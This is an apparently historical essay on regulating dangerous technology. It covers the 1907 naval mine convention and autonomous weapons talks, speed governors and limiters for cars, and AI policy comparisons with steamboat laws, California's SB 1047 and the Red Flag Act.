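The Chinese delegation told the 1907 conference that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. Coasters, fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk with everyone aboard, and two years after the war China was still equipping vessels to remove and destroy floating mines. The death toll was an official estimate, and where everyone aboard had died, no survivors could confirm that a mine had sunk the boat. Captain Ottley, the British naval delegate, pointed out that relatively few ships used those waters and said the same mines near Dover or Gibraltar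 would have caused a series of catastrophes.

### The Convention's rules

Article 1 of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after anyone stopped controlling them. Chatham House explains that the hour gave a warship time to escape a pursuer while limiting the danger to everyone else. A German admiral objected that an hour was too short to protect a weak force fleeing a stronger one. But a pursuer travelling at 20 knots covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so the limit would matter only if the pursuer was more than 20 nautical miles behind.

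An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose. A designer could do this by using the pull of the mooring cable to hold the firing circuit closed, so that the circuit opened if the cable snapped. Torpedoes had to become harmless if they missed.

Article 2 banned contact mines off an enemy's coast only if intercepting commercial shipping was their "sole object", so a navy could evade the ban by naming a second purpose, such as hindering warships using the same port. Germany's delegate complained that the rule depended on motive and would be hard to apply. France and Germany excluded Article 2 when they ratified the treaty, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record of the parties.

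Countries at war that used anchored mines had to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to announce the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit", which left the timing largely to them. Neutral countries had a stricter duty to warn shipowners before laying mines off their own coasts. After a war, each country had to do its utmost to remove its own mines. It also had to tell a former enemy the location of any anchored mines it had laid off that enemy's coast.

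Under Article 6, countries whose existing mines did not meet the requirements promised to convert them "as soon as possible". Britain had wanted deadlines of one year for unanchored mines and three for anchored ones. Without a deadline, a government could keep using its old mines and plead lack of time or money. Turkey declined to promise any conversion.

Article 7 made the Convention apply only when every country fighting in a war was a party to it, so one small ally outside the treaty could release all the others from their obligations.

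The Convention set no limit on where a country at war could lay anchored mines, even on the high seas. It also did not provide for inspecting mines or punishing violations. The Dutch had proposed that a country should pay for any neutral lives or property its mines destroyed, but the final text left this out. Britain attached a declaration that it could still contest the legality of practices the Convention did not prohibit.

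### Why Britain's proposals failed

Dunley writes that Britain pushed for a ban on mines and that Germany and the United States thwarted it. Britain's draft was narrower than a complete ban. It would have outlawed unanchored mines and anchored mines that stayed live after breaking loose. Navies could have laid other anchored mines only in their own or the enemy's territorial waters, or within ten miles of the shore batteries of a fortified naval port.

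These limits suited Britain, which had the strongest navy and therefore the most to lose from a cheap weapon that could sink a battleship. Italy's naval delegate argued that mines gave weaker navies an affordable defence, and that a ship fleeing a stronger one might need to drop them as a last resort. Mines still have this cost advantage. *Hormuz and the Era of Asymmetry*, a June 2026 article by the retired naval men Vianello and Giorguli, counts them among the weapons that give the weaker side a very good return on its money.

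Germany objected mainly to the limits on where mines could be laid. Its delegates said that a blockading fleet might lie 20 miles or more offshore, well beyond the three miles of territorial water in the committee's draft, so the defender had to be able to lay mines there. The American draft banned unanchored mines but allowed anchored ones wherever fighting was under way. In Dunley's view, the United States government eventually decided that the value of a cheap and flexible weapon outweighed the humanitarian objections to it.

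The voting rule made strict limits harder to pass. The committee kept only proposals that more than half of the delegations voted for, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unanchored mines for five years | 15 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Keep anchored mines within territorial waters | 15 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Allow anchored mines only to defend a country's own coast | 16 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
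| Set deadlines for converting old mines | 17 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

All four proposals had more supporters than opponents, but none became part of the Convention. The first proposal complicates Dunley's account, because Germany proposed it and Britain and the United States voted for it. Japan, Italy and the Netherlands were among its opponents. Dunley's explanation fits the dispute over location better.

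Britain also helped to remove a restriction. An early draft allowed anchored mines on the high seas near the fighting, provided they became harmless within two hours after the navy that laid them left. The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, called the two-hour mechanism impracticable and said the article would let navies strew the high seas with mines. He persuaded 28 delegations to delete the article. The limits on location then failed as well, so anchored mines had no geographic limit or time limit.

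Satow told the final session that the result was a partial and insufficient solution. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein replied for Germany that conscience and good sense would be the surest guides for sailors, and that rules that navies could not follow in wartime would weaken respect for the law.

### From August 1914

According to Dunley, Germany used mines from the outset of the First World War with little regard for neutrals or civilians. He found Britain's behaviour more surprising. Prime Minister Herbert Asquith had called mines "a hellish device", but within weeks the Cabinet was discussing whether to use them specifically against neutral ships, and by October 1914 Asquith had ordered their use "on a Napoleonic scale".

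Strictly speaking, the Convention did not apply to this war. Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Belgium had all ratified it. But the signature page in the official American text, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), is blank for Russia and Montenegro, and Serbia signed without ratifying. All three were fighting by early August 1914, so under Article 7 the Convention did not bind the others.

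The Convention's parties had also promised to reopen the question of mines six months before its first seven years ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. That conference never met, and the date fell in July 1916, during the First World War. The Convention stayed in force unchanged because no country had to renew it.

Dunley concludes that arms control failed even though British society almost unanimously condemned mines. He gives three reasons. Mines were cheap and effective. It was hard to prove who had laid them, which undermined the trust that arms control depends on. And each major power expected its opponents to use mines, so it prepared to use them too.

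Britain's rapid change of policy supports the first and third reasons. It is harder to say how much distrust mattered, because the Convention was so permissive that navies could have done much of what they planned without breaking it. A treaty with the limits Britain proposed might also have collapsed in 1914, but those limits were never adopted.

### Influence on later law

Steven Haines, a legal scholar writing for the US Naval War College, judges the Convention more favourably. He accepts that it had serious shortcomings, but finds that it helped to shape customary law. Customary law binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty, because they generally follow its rules and regard them as obligatory. Haines thinks that the Convention's rules have customary status only for contact mines, as quoted in Plotnikov's *International Law on Naval Mines* (2025). Combined with other customary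 law, these rules also led to the rules on all sea mines in the San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare that experts wrote in the 1990s.

Chatham House's summary states outright that the Convention has become customary law. Plotnikov, a Ukrainian lawyer, gives more weight to the objections. Article 7 expressly limits the Convention to its parties. Only 28 countries have ratified it, whereas more than 150 have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Russia, Spain and Portugal never joined the Convention.

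The International Court of Justice has also referred to the Convention in two cases without calling it customary law. In the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines damaged British warships off Albania in 1946, the Court held that Albania should have warned ships about the minefield. It based that duty on general principles, including elementary considerations of humanity, and said the Convention applied only in wartime. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, it mentioned the Convention's duty to notify.

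Plotnikov writes in his abstract that the Convention has "highly likely" become customary law, but his argument supports only his narrower conclusion that it applies older principles that bind everyone, such as the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Practice gives this conclusion some support. For example, the British, American and New Zealand military manuals apply the rules to sea mines in general, including influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without touching it. But accepting rules on paper doesn't guarantee compliance, and Asquith's government had accepted the Convention itself.

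The two conclusions are compatible because Dunley asks whether the Convention restrained navies in 1914, while Haines asks what lawyers later built on it. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* adds that the Convention's approach of limiting indiscriminate effects contributed to the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Naval mines remain legal. *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law* counts more than fifty countries that hold them and 24 mining events since the Second World War.

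Dunley's point about deniability also still applies. Anchored mines have come adrift in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Plotnikov notes that their origin is hard to establish, partly because Russia, according to Ukraine, seized Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014. On 2 December 2026 Iran's navy said that two oil tankers had hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz the night before, according to Xinhua's *Iran says 2 oil tankers hit mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The navy blamed the use of unauthorised routes, and the report did not identify who had laid the mines. Iran signed the 1907 Convention but never ratified it, so under Article 7 the treaty does not apply to any war in which Iran fights.

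### The mine in the debate on autonomous weapons

Dunley calls early mines the most basic form of autonomous weapon. Whether the label fits depends on the definition, and Mickevičiūtė quotes two in *Lessons from the past for weapons of the future*. The philosopher Peter Asaro's definition covers any automated system that can start using lethal force without a specific, conscious human decision, so it clearly includes contact mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition covers weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A contact mine meets that definition only if being struck by a ship counts as selecting it.

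Campaigners and historians have drawn opposite lessons from the case. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Bonnie Docherty told governments on behalf of Human Rights Watch that the law has a history of banning weapons without human control. She cited the one-hour rule, which covered only unanchored mines, but described it as covering all sea mines. An anchored mine could stay live for years with nobody controlling it, and the conference had deleted the two-hour rule that would have come closest to what she described.

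Docherty could have made a better argument from mines detonated from the shore, which the Convention did not regulate. Captain Ottley told the conference that nobody could object to them. The delegates evidently thought that having a person at the switch made an important difference, even though they did not require it.

Dunley's lesson for the negotiators is that moral agreement is not enough unless the disadvantages of using such a weapon also outweigh its advantages and countries have enough transparency to trust that others are complying. Transparency may be even harder for autonomous weapons than for mines. An inspector could open a mine and see whether its safety switch worked, but a software update can change how a drone chooses targets without changing how it looks.

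The ban on blinding laser weapons is a more encouraging precedent. Mickevičiūtė points out that governments banned them in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. The ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which countries can add protocols on particular weapons. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) argues that this treaty's history is a better guide than abstract debate about autonomous weapons. But armies probably gave up less by renouncing blinding lasers than navies would have given up by renouncing mines in 1907, when mines had just proved effective.

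Some of the 1907 rules might transfer directly. Plotnikov imagines an AI-controlled sea drone, anchored off an enemy coast, that attacks ships matching the description of a warship. The drone would still be a threat after the war, and he considers Article 5's duty to remove mines the closest existing rule. The rule on mines that break loose may transfer less well. According to Chatham House's summary, a mine that can tell targets apart need not become harmless when it comes adrift, as long as its programming limits it to legitimate targets. The safety of that exception depends on how well the mine recognises those targets.

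### The decision in Geneva

Members of the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that they had before them a proposal from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution, which Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

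On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from those two countries. The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a majority favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology were reluctant.

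In 1907 the strongest navy wanted strict limits on mines, while weaker navies defended them as a cheap way to offset its advantage. In 2026, however, two of the strongest military powers resisted limits on autonomous weapons. They may change their minds if these weapons become cheap enough to threaten them as mines once threatened British battleships. Even if they do not, a non-binding text could have some effect. The San Remo Manual is not binding, but Britain borrowed extensively from it when writing its 2004 military manual.

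## Speed governors for cars

On 6 November 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected, by more than six to one, a proposal to require every car in the city to carry a device that stopped it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. The proposal would have made an automatic device compulsory, whereas the governments at The Hague had argued about restricting one. Since 2024 the European Union has required all new cars to have a version that the driver can override, and some American states have begun to order a version that can't be overridden for people who speed repeatedly.

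### Limits that drivers ignored

American governments first tried to control cars with very low speed limits. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) finds that the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles an hour in 1906. According to Cincinnati Magazine, laws in 1917 limited cars to 8 miles an hour in Cincinnati's business district and 15 in residential districts. In return, pedestrians had to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Police arrested a schoolteacher for crossing the wrong way after she got off a streetcar, but motorists generally ignored the speed limits. Cars were soon killing more than 100 people a year in the city.

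Inventors had already built governors for cars. Scientific American's *Automatic Speed Governor* describes one in which a speedometer was wired to a circuit-breaker through a switch marked 10, 15, 20 miles an hour and so on. The owner chose the setting, and no driver could exceed it. Chicago's post office had governors on its mail trucks, and an Illinois legislator proposed using governors to hold all motor vehicles to 18 miles an hour. A device of this kind acted only when the car reached its limit, whereas the flyball governor on a steam engine adjusted the speed continuously.

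### The Cincinnati ordinance

In June 1922 a committee announced that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring a "mechanical speed regulating device" on all cars operating in Cincinnati. Eli G. Frankenstein, an attorney, chaired it. The other members were a railroad employee, a railroad auditor, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. None of them explained his motives in public. Cincinnati Magazine suggests that the railroad men may have resented losing passengers to cars, and that the letter carrier may have joined because he had to walk among cars every day.

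The campaign's entire budget of $1,392.66 came from Walter F. Pentlarge, who lived outside the city and ran a company that made barrel stoppers. In 1915 he had hit a four-year-old boy with his car. The boy was only slightly injured and was held to be at fault. The opposing side raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large corporations.

More than a tenth of the city's population, 42,000 people, had signed petitions for the ordinance by 1923. Its supporters told voters that their lives and their children's lives might depend on it. They bought quarter-page newspaper advertisements, while their opponents bought full-page ones.

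The opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. Realtors predicted that property values would collapse, and insurance executives predicted that premiums would soar. Congressman Alfred G. Allen expected the courts to find the ordinance unreasonable and refuse to enforce it. Much of this was exaggerated, but the opponents did raise one real problem with a local equipment rule. A car from outside Cincinnati could not legally enter without a governor, so they said the ordinance would build "a wall around the city".

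They also argued that governors were useless going downhill, because a driver could shift into neutral and coast. The governor could shut off the engine but could not apply the brakes. If a car starts down a hill at speed u and drops through a height h, its speed at the bottom, ignoring friction and air resistance, is

v = √(u² + 2gh).

Ignoring friction and air resistance, a car starting at 25 miles an hour would reach about 46 after descending 50 feet. The real speed would be somewhat lower, but Cincinnati is hilly, so drivers could speed downhill despite the governor. It would still prevent speeding on level streets, so calling it "useless" was an overstatement.

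The cap was also more than three times the 1917 limit for the business district, so a car with a working governor could still easily break that limit. This weakness seems to have had less attention. The device would have prevented only the fastest driving, but that was still useful because a car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 35 miles an hour as at 25.

The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Even if everyone who voted for it had signed a petition, two thirds of the signers did not vote for it. Some may not have been eligible to vote, and others probably signed without much thought or changed their minds during the campaign. The opponents spent about five times as much as the supporters, but less for each vote they received (8 cents, compared with 10). The money probably helped the opponents, but it is unclear how many people would have rejected the ordinance anyway.

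Cincinnati recorded 103 deaths from cars in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. The number of cars was growing too, so these figures do not show how many people governors would have saved. Estimating that would require comparing Cincinnati with a similar city that had adopted them.

### Norton's argument

The historian Peter Norton considers the vote a turning point well beyond Cincinnati. Before the 1920s, he argues, most Americans saw city streets as something like parks, open to anyone who did not obstruct or endanger others. On that view, fast cars were intruders, and the obvious remedy was to slow them down. But speed was the main reason to buy a car, so a governor threatened the car's main appeal in a way that fines for bad driving did not.

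In *Fighting Traffic*, Norton writes that car dealers, motoring clubs and manufacturers first organised in Cincinnati in 1923 to change what people thought streets were for. *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) summarises the campaign against the ordinance, which included letters to motorists and had help from dealers, local clubs and the Detroit car makers. After winning, the industry lobbied for traffic laws that gave cars priority and restricted where people could walk.

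Safety campaigns also used ridicule. A "jay" was an unsophisticated country person, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a parade in New York a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Norton thinks the motor industry borrowed the technique from industrial safety posters, which used a foolish cartoon worker to teach employees that accidents were their own responsibility.

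Norton's own evidence shows that much of the effort to move responsibility to pedestrians began before the Cincinnati vote. In 1920, Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, was asking for more attention to jaywalkers, and a San Francisco safety campaign put pedestrians through mock trials. The Boy Scouts of Grand Rapids were handing out their cards in 1921. KCUR (2026), a Kansas City radio station, reports that the city began arresting jaywalkers in 1912. Norton told Hill (2025) that Minneapolis and Boston had rules for pedestrians by 1910 but barely enforced them. The vote therefore cannot have started the effort, but it may still have united an industry that had been acting city by city. A slump in car sales in 1923 and 1924 gave the companies another reason to cooperate.

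Historians also disagree about how much the public wanted the change. Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, concluded that people chose to make driving easier because they preferred it to public transport. Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, denies that a democratic majority chose the new street. The Cincinnati vote complicates his argument, because a very large majority rejected the governor, and the opposition included doctors and trade unions as well as people who sold cars. But the vote was not about whether children should give up the street, and voters could reject a device that would isolate their city without agreeing to that.

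Americans in the 1920s had different remedies for traffic deaths than later generations, but that does not mean they were indifferent to them. *Four Paradigms* (2015), which UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* credits to Norton, warns historians against that inference. It divides American traffic safety into four periods. In the first, up to the 1920s, people mostly blamed drivers.

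Police remained interested in governors after 1923. In a magazine survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs wanted cities to require them and 161 did not. The survey did not specify a speed, however, and the chiefs' suggestions ranged from 20 to 55 miles an hour, so agreeing on a particular cap would have been harder.

### Caps on trucks

Governments later found it easier to limit the speed of trucks than of cars. Heavy trucks in the European Union have had limiters since the 1990s, set at 90 kilometres an hour (56 miles an hour). In 2016 two American federal agencies proposed requiring limiters on new trucks and buses weighing more than 26,000 lb. They estimated that a limit of 60 miles an hour would save 162 to 498 lives a year, compared with 63 to 214 at 65 miles an hour and 27 to 96 at 68, but they did not choose a speed.

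Many independent truckers objected that cars would run into trucks moving more slowly than the traffic around them. In July 2025 the agencies withdrew the proposal, saying that gaps in the data left its costs and benefits too uncertain. The top of each estimated range had been at least three times the bottom.

### Reading the local limit

The Cincinnati governor would have applied the same cap on every street. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can instead follow the legal limit from one road to the next. It uses satellite positioning to locate the car and a digital map to find the limit for that road. Many cars also have a camera that reads speed signs, which helps where roadworks have changed the limit or the map is out of date.

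A system that reads speed limits from a map or from road signs can get them wrong. It may confuse a motorway with the slower road beside it, or miss a sign hidden by a lorry. Such a mistake is an irritation if the system only warns the driver, but a system that caps the speed could hold a car at 30 miles an hour in traffic moving at 70. An override guards against this danger, but it also lets drivers ignore a limit that the system has read correctly.

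The European Union requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance but allows drivers to override it. The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* explains that the requirement applied to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars sold from July 2024. Manufacturers can choose from four kinds of feedback. Two begin with a visual signal and add a sound or a vibration if the driver does not slow down. In the third, the accelerator pedal pushes back against the driver's foot. The fourth slows the car automatically, but the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

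This choice makes the rule easy for manufacturers to meet. A car that gives a brief warning sound and a car that slows itself down both comply, although they probably affect speeding very differently. The wider European law is intended to save 25,000 lives and prevent 140,000 serious injuries, according to Autovista24's *What is the General Safety Regulation?* Those figures cover a whole package of equipment, including automatic braking and lane-keeping, rather than speed assistance alone.

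The next phase of that law took effect on 7 July 2026 and added other equipment, such as emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). A stricter approach to speed, with limits controlled by satellite positioning, could follow as early as 2030, according to Hughes's *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (2026).

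California came close to requiring new cars to warn speeding drivers. A bill by state senator Scott Wiener originally required a device to stop new cars from going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. Legislators weakened this to a single visual and audible warning at the same threshold, starting with 2030 models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weaker bill in September 2024. He argued that the federal government already set vehicle safety standards and was studying the technology, and that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of regulations. Opponents of the Cincinnati measure had made a similar objection about the city limits.

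### What the trials found

In a 2005 paper for a British government project, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated how many crashes speed warnings and speed caps would prevent. If every vehicle in Britain had a system that only advised the driver, they predicted, injury crashes would fall by 10 per cent and fatal crashes by 18 per cent. With a cap that drivers could not override, the reductions would be 20 and 37 per cent. These figures come from a model of how crashes depend on speed, and nobody has checked them against crash counts from a country where every car has a cap.

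Between 2004 and 2006, British researchers tested an intermediate system on the road that kept the car within the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. They lent equipped cars to 79 drivers for about six months each. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The researchers could therefore compare each driver's behaviour with and without the system, and see whether any improvement lasted after it was switched off.

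Frank Lai and Carsten reported that the system reduced speeding, especially at the highest speeds, and made speeds more uniform. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and those whose safety would have benefited most overrode it most. The trial was too small to measure crashes. Its findings on overriding are more useful because they record what drivers did rather than what they said they would do.

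New York City began using similar technology on its own vehicles in 2022, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025). The first trial had 50 vehicles, whose drivers could press a button to suspend the speed cap for 15 seconds. The city reported that the vehicles stayed within the system's limits 99 per cent of the time and that hard braking fell by 36 per cent. A later federal evaluation found that time spent speeding fell by about 64 per cent. The city is now extending the technology to all its non-emergency vehicles, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget*. Private motorists might use the override button more freely than city employees, who know that their employer can check how they drive.

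### Limiters for repeat speeders

If the worst drivers are the most likely to override a limiter, one answer is to remove the override only from their cars. Virginia's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets judges do this. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which a driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 miles an hour on one street and 45 on another.

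*Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) reports that judges may order a limiter for anyone convicted of driving at least 20 miles an hour over the limit, or above 85 on any road. They must order one, for between 60 days and six months, if the driver was going faster than 100. Street racers may have to use one for up to two years. Tampering with the device can bring up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500.

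Supporters compare the limiter with the ignition interlock, which makes a convicted drunk driver pass a breath test before the car will start. They see the limiter as a better punishment than taking away a licence, because people in most of the United States need to drive to get to work. A suspension also works only if the driver obeys it, and *Governing* cites research suggesting that 75 per cent of people with suspended licences continue to drive.

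Other places have adopted the idea or are considering it.

| Place | Who would get a limiter | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of reckless driving or street racing | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving | Law passed, with the programme expected by the end of 2026 |
| Maryland | Drivers with a record of extreme or repeated speeding | Pilot due to start in October 2026 and run through 2031 |
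| New York City | Owners of vehicles with 16 or more camera tickets in 12 months | Signed in May 2026 |
| Illinois | Drivers with two serious speeding or reckless driving offences in 12 months | Signed in June 2026 |
| Washington state | Drivers convicted of excessive speeding or reckless driving | Due to start on 1 January 2029 |
| Michigan | Repeat and extreme speeders | Bill being drafted in November 2026 |
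| Georgia | Drivers convicted of street racing | Vetoed by the governor |

*New Illinois law will require speeders to install limiters in vehicles* (Neveau, 2026) describes the Illinois terms, and *Tougher speeding law is in development* (Daily Press, 2026) covers Michigan. These programmes are too new to show whether they prevent crashes. By mid-July, Boleman could not confirm that any Virginia judge had ordered a limiter.

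New York's law differs from Virginia's because a camera identifies a car rather than its driver. Even if someone else was driving, the owner has to fit and pay for the limiter, unless he or she cannot afford it. According to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*, the limiter must stay in place for at least a year, or two years for a second offence and three for a third. The law therefore covers a family car that several people drive too fast, but an offender could still borrow a car without a limiter.

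Streetsblog reports that the city's transportation department has to create the programme and notify the owners, who then have to buy the devices. According to The Post Millennial, the law takes effect a year after its signing, which would be in May 2027. An owner who refuses to fit a limiter faces rising fines and then loses the vehicle's registration. Limiters were supposed to restrain drivers who ignore licence suspensions, but the most stubborn of them may also be willing to drive an unregistered car.

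## What writers on AI policy have drawn from this history

Writers on AI policy have paid little attention to speed governors, but they often bring up steam boilers and an 1865 British law on steam-powered road vehicles. They mostly use these cases to argue about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

### Steamboats and California's SB 1047

The most detailed comparison is *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, which Keith Lindsey wrote as a law student. The paper compares California's SB 1047 with the Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. A new Board of Frontier Models would have supervised them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

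Lindsey concludes from the history of steamboats that rules should be specific and cover how people use a technology as well as how they build it, and that a central body of experts should enforce them.

The explosion figures give some support to specific rules. The vague 1838 Act had no measurable effect, while explosions after the detailed 1852 Act were about 65 per cent below the expected rate. But the 1852 Act also put inspectors on salaries, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to its detailed rules. Some of the detailed requirements were bad, such as the demand for alloys that melted within a few degrees of a target. France had far more detailed rules for factory boilers than Britain, but in the 1860s the two countries had roughly the same rate of explosions.

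The case for central enforcement is weaker. The measured improvement began in 1853, when local boards ran the inspections, and Congress did not put one official in charge until 1871. Lindsey writes that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after that, but in June 1904 the General Slocum burned in New York, killing about a thousand people, a few weeks after the central service's inspectors had passed it as fit.

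Lindsey's best-supported argument is about how machines are used. In July 1852 the steamboat Henry Clay, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival down the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed the 1852 Act 33 days later but did not ban racing. Lindsey jokes that Congress, by regulating only the machinery, created the steamboat equivalent of Formula One. Other cases support the argument. The Sultana was grossly overcrowded, and the railway company in the Hexthorpe collision had suspended its signalling system for race week.

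Lindsey also faults SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and the new board, as the 1838 Act had left them to inspectors. The comparison is unfair because the 1871 Act, which he praises, also left many rules to a board. The trouble with the 1838 Act was that each inspector set his own standard and took his fee from the boat's owner.

### Where to set the threshold

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and cost more than $100 million. The two limits were roughly equivalent in 2024, but computing gets cheaper. Lindsey cites a think tank's projection that 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model with three times the operations limit without it being covered. From 2027 a state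 agency could have changed the operations limit, but it could not have lowered the cost limit.

Better training methods cause a similar problem. Training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 3 per cent of the operations SB 1047 set as its limit, yet the model outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability. An early draft of the bill had covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the limit, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from the industry.

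This is Lindsey's best criticism, and French factory boilers are a closer precedent for it than steamboats. The French thickness formula ignored the quality of the iron, just as a count of operations ignores the quality of the training method. The American law of 1871 used the strength of each plate instead. Lawmakers could do the same for AI only if someone could measure a model's dangerous abilities about as reliably as a testing machine measures the strength of iron.

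Lindsey would also like developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. The yearly pressure test for steamboat boilers served a similar purpose. It was useful because it strained the boiler much as steam did, although it did not test for the danger of low water.

### The Red Flag Act

Lindsey cites the Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, as a warning against regulating too hard. The act required any self-propelled vehicle on the road to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles an hour on open roads and 2 in towns, with a fine of up to £10.

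MPs were thinking of traction engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, and one described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. But the Act covered any road vehicle not pulled by animals, so it later applied equally to a one-ton motor car. As early as the 1865 debate, an MP named Ayrton argued that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones, and that 10 miles an hour might suit London better than 2.

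The Independent, like Lindsey, says the flag requirement lasted until 1896, but according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014), an Act of 1878 had already dropped it. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says the 1878 Act cut the walker's distance ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards and let local authorities decide about the flag. The Act did not specify the flag's size, so Henry Hewetson, an agent for Benz, sent his small son ahead with a pencil and an inch of red ribbon, which infuriated the police.

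The person walking in front was a much bigger nuisance than the flag, because he held the car to walking pace. In January 1896 a constable in Kent stopped William Arnold for driving a Benz at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking ahead. Motor Sport reports that the fines and costs came to more than £4. A new Act that November raised the limit to 14 miles an hour, which local government boards could reduce to 12.

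### Did the Act hold back British motoring?

Lindsey repeats a common claim that the Act delayed British motoring by three decades and made the country lose its early lead. He concludes that the Act did far more harm than good, although he says in a footnote that proving the damage is beyond the article's scope.

The dates weaken the claim. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced their petrol cars in the 1880s, so the law could have held back such cars for only about the last ten of its thirty years. Popular versions of the story tend to blur the dates. Kyprianou, in a blog post for the Open University's law school, describes stagecoach and railway companies in the mid-nineteenth century as facing "the looming spectre of the automobile", decades before Benz sold one.

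The Act may have done more harm to steam carriages, which British engineers had been building since the 1830s. But Britain also fell behind because its successful railways and cheap coal gave engineers less reason to work on petrol engines, according to Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023). American car makers, who faced no such national law, also started later than the Germans.

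Arnold's fines make it plausible that the law discouraged motoring in the early 1890s. Showing that Britain lost an industry because of it would require evidence of what British engineers and investors would have done without the law, such as records of projects it led them to abandon or move abroad.

The Red Flag Act also fits awkwardly with the advice Lindsey draws from steamboat regulation. Its rules were highly specific and controlled use, but its main defect was that only Parliament could adapt them to lighter vehicles. Under the 1871 steamboat law, by contrast, a board could revise many of the rules every year. Lindsey does recommend regular review, and the two histories suggest that detailed rules are much safer when they are easy to change.

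### Boilers and regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) contrast AI with boilers. They argue that governments have left the details of AI rules largely to private standards bodies, whose committees are made up mainly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Clark works at the AI company Anthropic.

Hadfield and Clark see a lack of technical detail and a lack of democratic control in this. Canada's safety rules for toys specify how fast a flame may spread across a doll's fabric, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is "fair". Democratic control matters because deciding what counts as fair is a political choice. They think private standards were acceptable for boilers because "we can all agree that boilers on riverboats should not explode".

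Everyone agreed on that, but they disagreed about nearly everything else, including where boilers could stand, who controlled the valves and whether the state could inspect them.

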